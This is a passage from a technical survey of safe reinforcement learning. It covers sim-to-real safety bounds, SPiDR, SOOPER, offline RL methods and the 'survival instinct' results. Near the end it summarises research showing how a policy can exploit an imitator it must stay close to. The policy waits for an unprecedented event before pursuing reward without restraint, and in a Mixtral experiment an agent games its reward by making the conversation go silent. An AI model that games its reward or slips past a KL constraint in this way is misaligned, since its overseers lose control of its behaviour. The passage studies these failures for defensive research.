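Suppose that a robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The simulator gives each possible next state $s'$ a probability $\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$, while the true probability is $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The total variation distance between the two is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \big|\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big| ,$$

which equals the largest gap between the two probabilities of any single event. If the wheels slip on 1 step in 1,000 in the simulator and on 2 in 1,000 on the real floor, and everything else matches, the distance is 0.001.

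Let $e$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Suppose a simulated robot and a real one start in the same state and follow the same policy. Their next-state distributions have at least $1-e$ of their probability in common. We can therefore pair up their random outcomes so that both robots reach the same next state with probability at least $1-e$, without changing how either robot behaves by itself. While they are in the same state, they can take the same action, so the argument applies again at the next step. The robots therefore stay together for $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^T$.

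The real robot can have a violation that the simulated one avoids only if the two have separated. This gives

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{violation within } T) \;\le\; P_{\text{sim}}(\text{violation within } T) + 1 - (1-e)^T .$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the last part is $1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$. A guide with a 1% chance of a violation in the simulator could therefore have up to a 19% chance on the real robot. The table shows the largest possible increase, in percentage points, for other errors and episode lengths.

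| Error per step, $e$ | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 18 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 87 | almost 100 |

To keep the increase below one percentage point over 200 steps, $e$ must be no more than about 0.00005.

### What the bound overstates and what it leaves out

The increase is largest if the simulated robot never has a violation and the real one has a probability $e$ of a violation at every step, whatever it does. Real errors are rarely this bad, because most differences between a simulated step and a real one are harmless, and a robot that observes its new position can often correct for them. If only one separation in 50 led to a violation, the increase would fall from 18 percentage points to about 0.4.

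Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are. If a simulator without randomness places the robot one millimetre from where it really ends up, $e$ is 1, the largest possible value. Random noise helps only a little. If the position has a standard deviation of one centimetre after each step, a systematic error of only 0.025 millimetres makes $e$ about 0.001.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A one-millimetre error then counts as one millimetre. Their bound on the real cost is

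$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, D ,$$

where $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost in simulation, $D$ is the average distance over the states and actions that the policy visits there, and $L$ is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$, that moving the robot by a metre can add at most 10 unsafe steps, and that the simulator is wrong by a millimetre per step. The increase is then at most $99 \times 10 \times 0.001 = 0.99$. A policy with a simulated cost of 4 would just meet a real limit of 5, but an error of two millimetres could take it over the limit.

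Engineers seldom know $L$ or $D$. A robot at the top of a staircase may be safe in one position but fall if it moves a centimetre further, which makes $L$ very large. Engineers also can't easily measure $e$. An event with a probability of 0.001 per trial has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials, and the bound depends on the largest error over every state and action, including states that no real robot has yet reached.

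Both bounds compare two worlds that have the same states and the same definition of danger, so they leave out any hazard that the simulator lacks, such as the patch of hot metal in the SaGui example. Faulty or delayed sensors cause a similar problem, because the policy responds to readings rather than to the true state. A car moving at 2 metres per second with a sensor delay of 50 milliseconds acts on a position 10 centimetres behind its true one. A simulator without the delay would give the policy different readings, and neither bound includes that difference unless the model includes the sensors.

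### Training over many simulators

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers train a single policy on many versions of the simulator, each with different values for properties such as friction, mass and motor strength. For a safety task, they typically require the average cost over these versions to stay within the limit.

A policy can meet a safety limit on average across simulators and still be unsafe on the real robot. For example, if its cost is 3 in nine simulators and 20 in the tenth, its average cost is 4.7, which meets a limit of 5. But on a real robot that resembled the tenth simulator, it would far exceed that limit.

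Varying the simulator during training doesn't help if every version is wrong in the same direction. In an example from As and colleagues, a robot chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state that is rewarding but unsafe. Suppose the first action leads there with a probability of 55% in every simulator but 60% in reality, the second with 50% in every simulator but 55% in reality, and the cost limit corresponds to 55%. Training selects the first action because it earns more and meets the limit in simulation, but the real robot then exceeds the limit, which the second action would have met.

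Another experiment widened the range of simulators for a race car. The car exceeded its cost limit in the test environment with every range of throttle settings, from the narrowest (0.4 to 0.6) to the widest (0.1 to 0.9).

Setting a stricter cost limit in simulation is even simpler. If an engineer expects up to 3 more unsafe steps in reality than in simulation and the real limit is 5, the policy can train with a limit of 2. This fails if the real system adds more than 5 unsafe steps, since the simulated limit can't be below zero. As and colleagues tested limits of 7.5 and 0 for a real race car. The stricter limit lowered the real cost, but the car was still unsafe with both. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the limit in simulation.

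They point out that a stricter limit also adds caution where it isn't needed. It reduces the allowance by the same amount for a policy that drives slowly across open floor, where the simulator may be accurate, as for one that skids around a corner.

### Charging for disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree. At each step of training, it works as follows:

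1. The policy chooses an action in one randomly chosen simulator, which produces the next state as usual.
2. Several other simulators predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. The algorithm computes the variance of each component of the predicted states and adds the variances together to get $v(s,a)$.
4. It replaces the cost with $c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, not the multiplier that adjusts to the cost.

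Any constrained algorithm can then train the policy on the new cost. Suppose three simulators differ in tyre grip. They predict that the car will be 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 metres from an obstacle in a slow turn, and 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 metres from it in a fast turn. The variances are about 0.00027 and 0.027. At $\lambda = 40$, the slow turn adds 0.01 to the cost and the fast turn adds 1.07, as much as an unsafe step. The policy therefore learns to slow down where tyre grip matters.

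The penalty tends to be high where one would expect trouble. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, it was highest with the pole near upright, where a small push can decide which way it falls. On a four-legged robot's trajectory, it rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

As and colleagues prove that the real policy is safe if the penalty is at least as large as the true effect of the simulators' errors. This proof doesn't establish whether disagreement is a good estimate of that effect. Their supporting theorem assumes that reality is statistically close to the mixture of simulators, and it includes an error term that remains however many simulators the engineers add. In the example with two actions, the simulators all make the same mistake, so the formula for $v$ would measure only ordinary chance, with a variance of 0.2475 for the riskier action and 0.25 for the safer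 one. The penalty would then make the limit slightly stricter without indicating which action is worse.

### SPiDR on two real robots

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving the arena. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever any joint neared the end of its range, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide.

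SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both robots, while policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the real robots. The result on the Go1 held with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The extra caution did little harm to performance, and the race car even earned more reward with SPiDR because the faster policies from domain randomisation often overshot the goal.

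With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. RAMU, another method for making policies robust to model errors, succeeded in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This is weaker evidence against RAMU than it seems, because RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomisation, and As and colleagues suggest that adding it might have helped.

They describe the transfer as zero-shot, meaning the policy is safe on the real robot without any practice there. But they use the real robot to choose $\lambda$. They start with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, test the resulting policy, then reduce $\lambda$ until the real cost is close to the limit. The first test is safe only if the starting value is high enough, and whether it is depends on the engineers' judgement of their simulator. On the race car, they compared values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65,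 and 45 gave a policy that was both safe and effective.

The tests also avoided some of the sensor problems that a simulator can omit. An external motion-capture system tracked the car's position, and As and colleagues chose joint limits as the Go1's constraint partly because its joint sensors are reliable. They also trained a policy that uses only camera images, but tested it in simulation.

### A laboratory stage

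*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) trains a robot to navigate indoors using its own camera. It adds a training stage called Lab between the simulator and the real world. Lab is more realistic than the simulator, and safety matters more there.

During the Lab stage, as in Recovery RL, a backup policy replaces actions that a safety critic rates as unsafe. The critic comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that scores a state by the worst moment still to come, assuming the robot acts as safely as it can. If the robot's distances from the nearest obstacle over the next four steps would be 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 metres, the score depends only on the smallest distance, 0.1 metres.

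For the step from Lab to reality, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* uses a type of guarantee known as a PAC-Bayes bound ("probably approximately correct"). Training produces a distribution $P$ over policies, and the engineers measure how often these policies fail in $N$ sampled environments. A common form of the bound says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{failure rate in new environments} \;\le\; \text{measured failure rate} + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}} ,$$

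where $P_0$ is a distribution that the engineers fixed before they used those environments. With 1,000 environments, a divergence of 10 nats and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is about 0.10. A measured success rate of 95% would then guarantee at least 85% in new environments.

The guarantees in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* for performance and safety in unseen environments range from 70% to 90%. A lower bound of 70% allows failure in up to 30% of cases. A PAC-Bayes bound also requires the new environments to come from the same distribution as the $N$ sampled ones. For example, if none of the sampled environments had a glass door, the bound gives no guarantee for a building with many glass doors.

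Hsu and colleagues also tested the pair of policies on a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces, and report that the policies generalised well. Ten spaces are enough to reveal a major failure of transfer, but far too few to check a safety rate of 90% with any precision.

### Learning on the real robot

SPiDR trains a policy entirely in the simulator. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, continues to learn on the real system and falls back on a guide policy when the predicted cost gets too close to the budget. The two methods work well together, and Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the guides in their tests of mismatched physics.

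SOOPER's guarantee requires engineers to state how wrong the simulator can be. If the simulator predicts a position of 2.00 metres with a margin of 5 centimetres, the guide policy has to be safe for every outcome from 1.95 to 2.05 metres. If a wet patch makes the robot slide to 2.20 metres, it is outside the margin and the guarantee no longer applies. Real data later improve the model, but safety in the first episodes depends on the original margin.

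The method tolerated some errors that its theory doesn't cover. In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues added random noise of up to ±0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The guides had trained without this noise, but the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. The researchers attribute this to the guides' cautious behaviour.

SOOPER controlled a real race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times per second despite delays in the car's motors and position measurements. Wendl and colleagues first trained the guide policy in a simulator based on the car's physics. In a second experiment, they trained it instead on 25,000 steps recorded from the real car, which took about ten minutes to collect. A policy from the simulator drove the car during the recording, so this experiment still relied on the simulator for safety at the start.

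*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) pre-trains a latent action space in simulation without a specific task, then uses it for reinforcement learning on a real robot that has to coordinate its whole body. In principle, this suits an imperfect simulator better than transferring a finished policy does. If a latent action moves the real arm 8 centimetres instead of the simulated 10, the policy trained on the real robot can learn to choose a larger action.

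A safety limit on the latent actions is harder to correct. Suppose latent actions between −1 and 1 move a simulated arm by at most 10 centimetres, which keeps it clear of a wall 12 centimetres away. If the same actions move the real arm by up to 13 centimetres, a permitted action can make it hit the wall, and the robot detects the error only from the collision.

### What the physical trials measured

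The table gives the main results from the race cars and the Go1. "Within the limit" refers to the average cost.

| Experiment | Runs | Safety | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR, race car | 5 | within the limit; far above it with domain randomisation alone | better than with domain randomisation |
| SPiDR, Go1 | 10 per policy | within the limit; far above it with domain randomisation alone | every trial completed |
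| SOOPER, race car, guide from the simulator | 5 | within the limit throughout learning | about twice the guide's reward |
| SOOPER, race car, guide from recordings | 5 | within the limit throughout learning | better than the guide |

These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. After ten trials without a fall, the true fall rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The race car's cost depends on collision energy, so touching a tyre at half the speed adds a quarter as much cost. A low total may therefore include several gentle contacts.

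SPiDR was tested on real robots with and without its penalty, but both versions had trained in simulation. Neither SPiDR nor SOOPER was compared on hardware with a robot that learns from scratch, and Wendl and colleagues show no competing method on the real car. This gap is understandable, because a robot without prior knowledge could destroy itself, but it means that estimates of how many real accidents a prior prevents come mostly from simulation. One exception is Thananjeyan and colleagues' test of Recovery RL on a surgical robot, which counted violations for several methods while they learned on the hardware, with three runs per method.

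The results also leave out the work of resetting the car. SOOPER learns in episodes, so someone or something has to return the car to its starting position after each one. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem, but neither they nor As and colleagues report how often a person had to intervene. A robot that needs an attendant every minute would be impractical in many workplaces, even if it stayed within its cost limit.

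The broader claims about these methods depend on tests that use a simulator in place of the physical system. SPiDR stayed within its safety limits on six simulated tasks and SOOPER on five, in each case after the simulated physics changed. The simulated race car, for example, trained with a model that ignores the forces between the tyres and the ground, then drove in one that includes them. In another of SPiDR's tests, a robot was up to 5% heavier than in training. Experimenters can run many such trials safely, but they choose the differences, and a real robot may differ in ways they haven't thought of.

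The evidence for SaGui, SAFER and SSkP comes entirely from simulation, with the same physics in the source and target tasks, so it doesn't show whether their priors would transfer to a physical robot.

### When the machines differ strongly

A manufacturer may install the same model of air compressor at hundreds of sites, each with its own tank and pattern of demand. *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2023) studies whether controllers from existing machines can help a new machine's controller learn. The controller sets the speeds of three compressors that supply a tank. It has to keep the pressure between 3 and 5 bar while using as little energy as possible, without knowing future demand.

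The goal is the same on every machine, but the dynamics differ far more than in most tests of transfer. Plisnier and colleagues varied the size of the tank and changed the compressors' parameters by up to 50%. A speed that keeps the pressure steady with a strong compressor may let the pressure fall below 3 bar with a weak one.

Controllers trained on 16 variants serve as advisors for a new learner. At each step, the method picks one advisor at random and the learner proposes many actions. The method then draws one of these actions with probability proportional to the advisor's probability density for it, so the advisor influences every action without fully determining it. For example, if there were only three proposals and the advisor's densities for them were in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, their probabilities of being drawn would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

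This worked better than continuing to train one old controller, and 16 advisors worked better than one. Performance eventually levelled off, however, and extra advisors didn't raise that level.

The early results are more worrying for safety, because performance dropped sharply a few episodes after learning began before recovering. Plisnier and colleagues explain that the advisors had shown the learner only good actions, so its critic rated all actions as good. The learner then settled on an arbitrary action and had to learn that it was poor. Each episode represents just over four hours of operation, so a ten-episode drop would affect a real machine for nearly two days.

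A backup controller runs all three motors at full speed for one step whenever the pressure falls below 3 bar. It relies only on a pressure reading, so it needs no model of the machine and works the same way on every variant. But it acts only once the pressure is too low, and a weak compressor may not be able to restore the pressure quickly.

Plisnier and colleagues simulated all the variants and reported reward rather than violations. Reward falls both when the motors waste energy and when the backup controller takes over, so we can't tell from the drop how often the pressure was too low. The simulator has to detect low pressure to start the backup controller, so counting the violations would have been easy.

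## Staying close to recorded behaviour as a form of safety

An engineer who has recordings of the real machine can avoid a simulator's errors by learning from the recordings. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset without acting in the environment, so training causes no accidents. The finished policy can still be dangerous, because the dataset contains only the outcomes of actions somebody took. Offline algorithms therefore discourage or rule out unfamiliar actions. Their designers wanted better reward predictions, but the same restriction can sometimes keep a robot out of danger without a cost signal.

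### Why unfamiliar actions look too good

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic by moving its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum covers every possible action, including those that nobody recorded in $s'$. For these, the critic can only extrapolate from other data.

Suppose a recorded action is worth 6, and the critic estimates it correctly. Ten unrecorded actions are each worth 5, but their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them is estimated to be better than the recorded action, and the highest of the ten estimates averages 8.1. Maximisation therefore tends to select the action whose value the critic most overestimates. The inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous state. If every step adds an overestimate of 2, the total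 error approaches 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

An offline agent can't try the overrated action, so it never gets the disappointing result that would lead an online agent to correct its critic. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several algorithms on recordings of Atari games, each made by a single policy. Most did worse than the policy that had made the recordings, and the best algorithms also had stable value estimates.

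### Three ways to stay near the data

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the actions over which the maximum is taken. Its simplest form includes only actions recorded in state $s'$. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), which introduced the method, proves that in an environment without randomness this version earns at least as much reward as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The guarantee does not cover safety cost.

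A robot rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so the practical version trains a generative model $G$ of the recorded actions. The policy is

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi_i} Q(s,\, a_i + \xi_i), \qquad a_i \sim G(\cdot \mid s), \quad |\xi_i| \le \Phi, \quad i = 1, \dots, n .$$

The model proposes $n$ actions, a second network adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and the critic selects the one with the highest estimated value. If recorded steering angles on a straight road have a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 2°, ten proposals will almost always lie within 6° of straight ahead. The critic may overrate a 25° turn, but that turn is never among the actions it compares. Raising $n$ gives the critic more actions to choose from but also makes unusual proposals more likely.

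TD3+BC keeps an ordinary policy and adds an imitation term. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - \lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average } |Q|},$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the balance between reward and imitation. If $\lambda Q$ rises by 4 for each degree to the left, the best compromise is to steer 2° to the left of the recorded angle. Beyond that, the squared distance grows faster than the predicted value.

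Staying close to the average of recorded actions can cause an accident. If drivers steer around an obstacle 5° to the left and 5° to the right equally often, the average angle, which minimises squared error, is 0° and steers the car into the obstacle. A generative model like the one in BCQ can represent the two routes separately.

Implicit Q-learning avoids asking about unrecorded actions at all. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, on the recorded actions alone, with the loss

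$$\big|\omega - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)\big|\, u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\omega$ above 0.5, the loss penalises $V$ more for being too low than for being too high. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 10 and half are worth 0, $V$ settles at 5 for $\omega = 0.5$, 9 for $\omega = 0.9$ and 9.9 for $\omega = 0.99$. It approaches the value of the best recorded action without ever taking a maximum over unknown ones.

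The policy then imitates the recorded actions with weights $\exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau\big)$. With $\tau = 3$, an action valued at 10 gets 28 times the weight of one valued at 0 in the same state. The exponential also magnifies mistakes, since overestimating an action by 6 multiplies its weight by 7.4. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance of these updates depends exponentially on the critic's error. The dependence is linear for the paper's own method, which follows the critic's slope as TD3+BC does.

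None of the three original methods includes a cost. If a recorded driver saved time by cutting a corner dangerously, all of them may learn to prefer that action.

### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that some offline algorithms learn safe and effective behaviour even when the reward is useless. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained policies on the altered data. The experiments covered five algorithms, 15 locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks.

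The table shows average scores for ATAC, an algorithm designed to be pessimistic about behaviour that the data do not support. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Hopper is a one-legged robot, Walker has two legs, and Cheetah is a running robot whose episodes never end early.

| Robot and source of recordings | Recordings | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Negated reward |
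|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Cheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 41.0 |

On recordings of a mediocre hopper, training with a reward of zero produced a score of 94.0, compared with 53.3 for imitating the same recordings. The robot also stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps in an episode, compared with 457 steps in the recordings and 541 with imitation.

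The comparison with the true reward needs more care, because Li and colleagues removed the steps where the robot fell only when the data had wrong rewards. On the random hopper data, zero reward scored 17 points more than the true reward, but removing the falls alone accounts for 13 of those points. The researchers also tuned the algorithm's settings separately for each dataset and kind of reward, choosing the settings that scored best in the simulator. The wrong-reward policies therefore benefited somewhat from the true reward, and an engineer with only a dataset could not tune them this way.

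### How pessimism keeps a robot upright

ATAC assigns a low value to behaviour that leads out of the data. If the data contains no falls, a robot lying on the ground, or about to hit it at an unusual angle, is in an unrecorded state. When every reward is zero, all behaviour that stays within the data is worth 0, while leaving the data appears to lead to a large loss. The policy therefore learns to avoid leaning too far, several steps before a fall would happen.

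The same reasoning explains why a negated reward can work. Li and colleagues' settings let the critic estimate losses at least twice as large as the loss from receiving the worst recorded reward forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a worst reward of −1, an agent that stays in the data loses at most 100, while one that leaves it can appear to lose 200. The negated reward then penalises hopping forward, but falling has a lower estimated value.

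Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a CMDP in which leaving the data is the only violation:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0 .$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the possibly wrong reward, and $c_\mu(s,a)$ is 1 if the data distribution gives the state-action pair zero probability and 0 otherwise. This tendency is called a survival instinct. A policy that has it takes more account of later consequences than one that imitates the data. If the recordings stop just before an accident, a policy that copies the last recorded action may go straight into it.

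Their safety guarantee, for policies trained on data with the right bias, has the form

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, P(\text{the policy has left the recorded states by step } t) \;\le\; O(\iota),$$

where $\iota$ shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Because of the discount, the guarantee says little about the distant future. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that always leaves the data at step 1,000 contributes only 0.00004 to the left-hand side.

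Some algorithms that stay near the data have this property to a lesser degree. When all rewards are zero, implicit Q-learning should weight all recorded actions equally and so reduce to imitation. On the mediocre Hopper data it scored 53.1, almost the same as imitation. CQL, which lowers the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions, fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on the mediocre Walker data when zeros replaced the true rewards.

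### What the dataset has to supply

Pessimism only keeps the policy inside the data. For the result to be useful, the ways of staying there must also be good ways of doing the task. Li and colleagues call this positive data bias and define it through the worst policy that the constrained problem allows. If $r$ is the true reward and $\pi^*$ the best policy for it, the data are $1/\varepsilon$-positively biased when

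$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi) \le \varepsilon + O(\delta)$$

for every wrong reward under consideration and every policy $\pi$ within $\delta$ of solving the constrained problem. A small $\varepsilon$ means that anything the policy can do without leaving the data is nearly as good as the best.

One source of such bias is the length of the recordings. In a grid world where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, a recording ended when the agent touched the lava. An agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest recordings were the successful ones. A pessimistic algorithm learned the same successful policy from each of three wrong rewards, while imitation failed.

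Hopper and Walker have a similar bias because their episodes end when the robot falls. Cheetah's episodes all have the same length, and the mixed Cheetah recordings contain both poor and excellent running. A policy can stay close to these recordings and run either way, so the wrong rewards roughly halved ATAC's score. A varied dataset can make a policy more dependent on its reward, which conflicts with the usual advice to collect the most diverse data possible.

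The robot-arm experiments tested new goals. Each dataset had ten trajectories from a scripted policy and 100 from a noisy version of it. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded with 88% of new goals after training with zero reward and 92% with negated reward, compared with 58% for imitation. On a bin-picking task, however, imitation succeeded with 72%, and ATAC with at most 49% under any reward, including the true one. Li and colleagues had also marked reaching the goal as the end of an episode. This created the bias, because successful and failed recordings would otherwise all have had the same length.

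Staying close to recorded behaviour does not entirely remove the need for a safety signal, because someone has to remove falls from the data. If the data include a fall and record it as the end of the episode, the algorithm treats lying on the ground as a state covered by the data, in which the robot can remain forever. Recognising the falls in order to delete them requires much the same information as a cost signal.

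Removing unsafe steps doesn't always work, either. Li and colleagues deleted every step with a cost from 16 navigation datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. Its average cost was within the benchmark's limit of 34.29 on nine tasks, but nearly six times the limit on one of the others. A policy that stayed among the remaining states would have had no cost. Li and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour is hard to learn from the tasks with the highest costs, since other methods did poorly there too. Other possible explanations are that the critic doesn't detect the exact edge of the data and that some of the remaining states are already dead ends.

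### How far a violation's probability can rise

A policy can stay entirely within the data and still repeat a rare recorded mistake far more often than the behaviour policy did. A limit on KL divergence restricts how much more often. Let $\beta$ be the behaviour policy, and let $P_\pi$ and $P_\beta$ be the distributions over trajectories of $T$ steps under the new policy and the old one. Both start in the same way and face the same physics, so those factors cancel when we divide one trajectory's probability by the other. Only the action probabilities remain, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum:

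$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \beta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big] \le Tk,$$

where $k$ is the largest divergence allowed at any step. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a decomposition of the same kind.

Now sort the trajectories into those with a violation and those without. This discards information about the trajectories, and discarding information never increases a KL divergence. If the chance of a violation is $p$ under the behaviour policy and $q$ under the new one, it follows that

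$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; Tk .$$

Suppose the behaviour policy fails in 0.1% of episodes of 100 steps. With $k = 0.0002$, the right-hand side is 0.02, and the left-hand side reaches that value when $q$ is about 1.2%. The table gives the results for other limits.

| KL divergence per step, in nats | Total over 100 steps | Highest possible chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
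| 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.36% |
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 1.2% |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 6.3% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 39% |

At 0.069 nats per step, the total reaches $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, and the bound permits a violation in every episode. A very small change in a policy can also exceed a harmless-looking limit. If the recorded steering angles have a standard deviation of 2°, shifting all of them by 0.4° gives a divergence of 0.02 nats per step. A limit of 0.0002 nats per step would allow a shift of only 0.04°. Most such shifts are harmless, but the bound describes the most dangerous way a policy could depart from the recordings.

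The assumptions are hard to meet. The sum covers the states that the new policy visits, but offline training usually measures divergence in the recorded states. The physics must be the same as when the recordings were made. An engineer also has to know $p$, and showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

Many algorithms penalise the divergence instead of limiting it, and a penalty gives no fixed bound. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best policy for such an objective, which multiplies the old probability of each outcome $x$ by an exponential of its reward:

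$$\pi^*(x) \propto \beta(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a violation occurs in 0.1% of outcomes and, because it saves time, earns 5 more reward than the rest. With $\alpha = 1$, its probability rises to 13%. If it earns 10 more, the probability is 96%.

### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

The bound requires the true behaviour policy, but an engineer often has only a model trained to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to such a model may offer little protection in unfamiliar situations.

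Part of the problem is that divergence is not symmetric. Training makes the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator small, but safety depends on the new policy's divergence from the demonstrator. Suppose a human driver never swerves onto the verge, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000 because a finite set of recordings cannot rule it out. The driver's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the driver.

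Cohen and colleagues then consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, with more weight on shorter programs. For any hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, such as the first snowfall, and afterwards predicts whichever actions earn the most reward. No recording made before the snowfall can distinguish the two. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis has at least $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the weight of the first.

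A new policy can exploit this by waiting for the event and then pursuing reward without restraint, with a total divergence from the imitator of at most $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$ nats. Nearly all of that divergence arises at the switch, and averaged over 10,000 steps it is at most 0.0014 nats per step. More recordings barely help, because their number affects the theorem's bound only through the complexity of the events that have not yet happened. Developers of self-driving cars have found that simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

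Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a large language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote those replies and was also the model the agent had to stay close to. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it no longer restrained the agent once the agent had found a rewarding strategy. They therefore set a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each episode of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

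With 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so the agent could reliably collect reward when both sides said nothing. Most of the divergence came in the first few responses, and staying silent after that added little. With 10 nats, the agent also moved towards silence, but less completely. A second language model chose the original teacher's behaviour over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

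A budget of 10 nats can make an event certain if its original probability is at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model. The experiment supports the idea that a policy can exploit simple, improbable behaviour in an imitator. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding strategies are generally simple, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

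Their remedy is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives going straight, turning left and turning right probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The cautious imitator uses 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the demonstrator is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator.

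Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic task, and it needs a person available to answer its requests for help. These requests become rarer, since the cube of their probability, summed over all time, is finite. But a fast-moving vehicle might still need help sooner than a person can give it.

Pessimism of the kind Li and colleagues studied is also a partial answer. A pessimistic policy tries not to cause unprecedented events, because they lie outside its data. But it cannot prevent the first snowfall, and neither its critic nor its recordings show how to drive in snow.

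### Penalising the states a policy reaches

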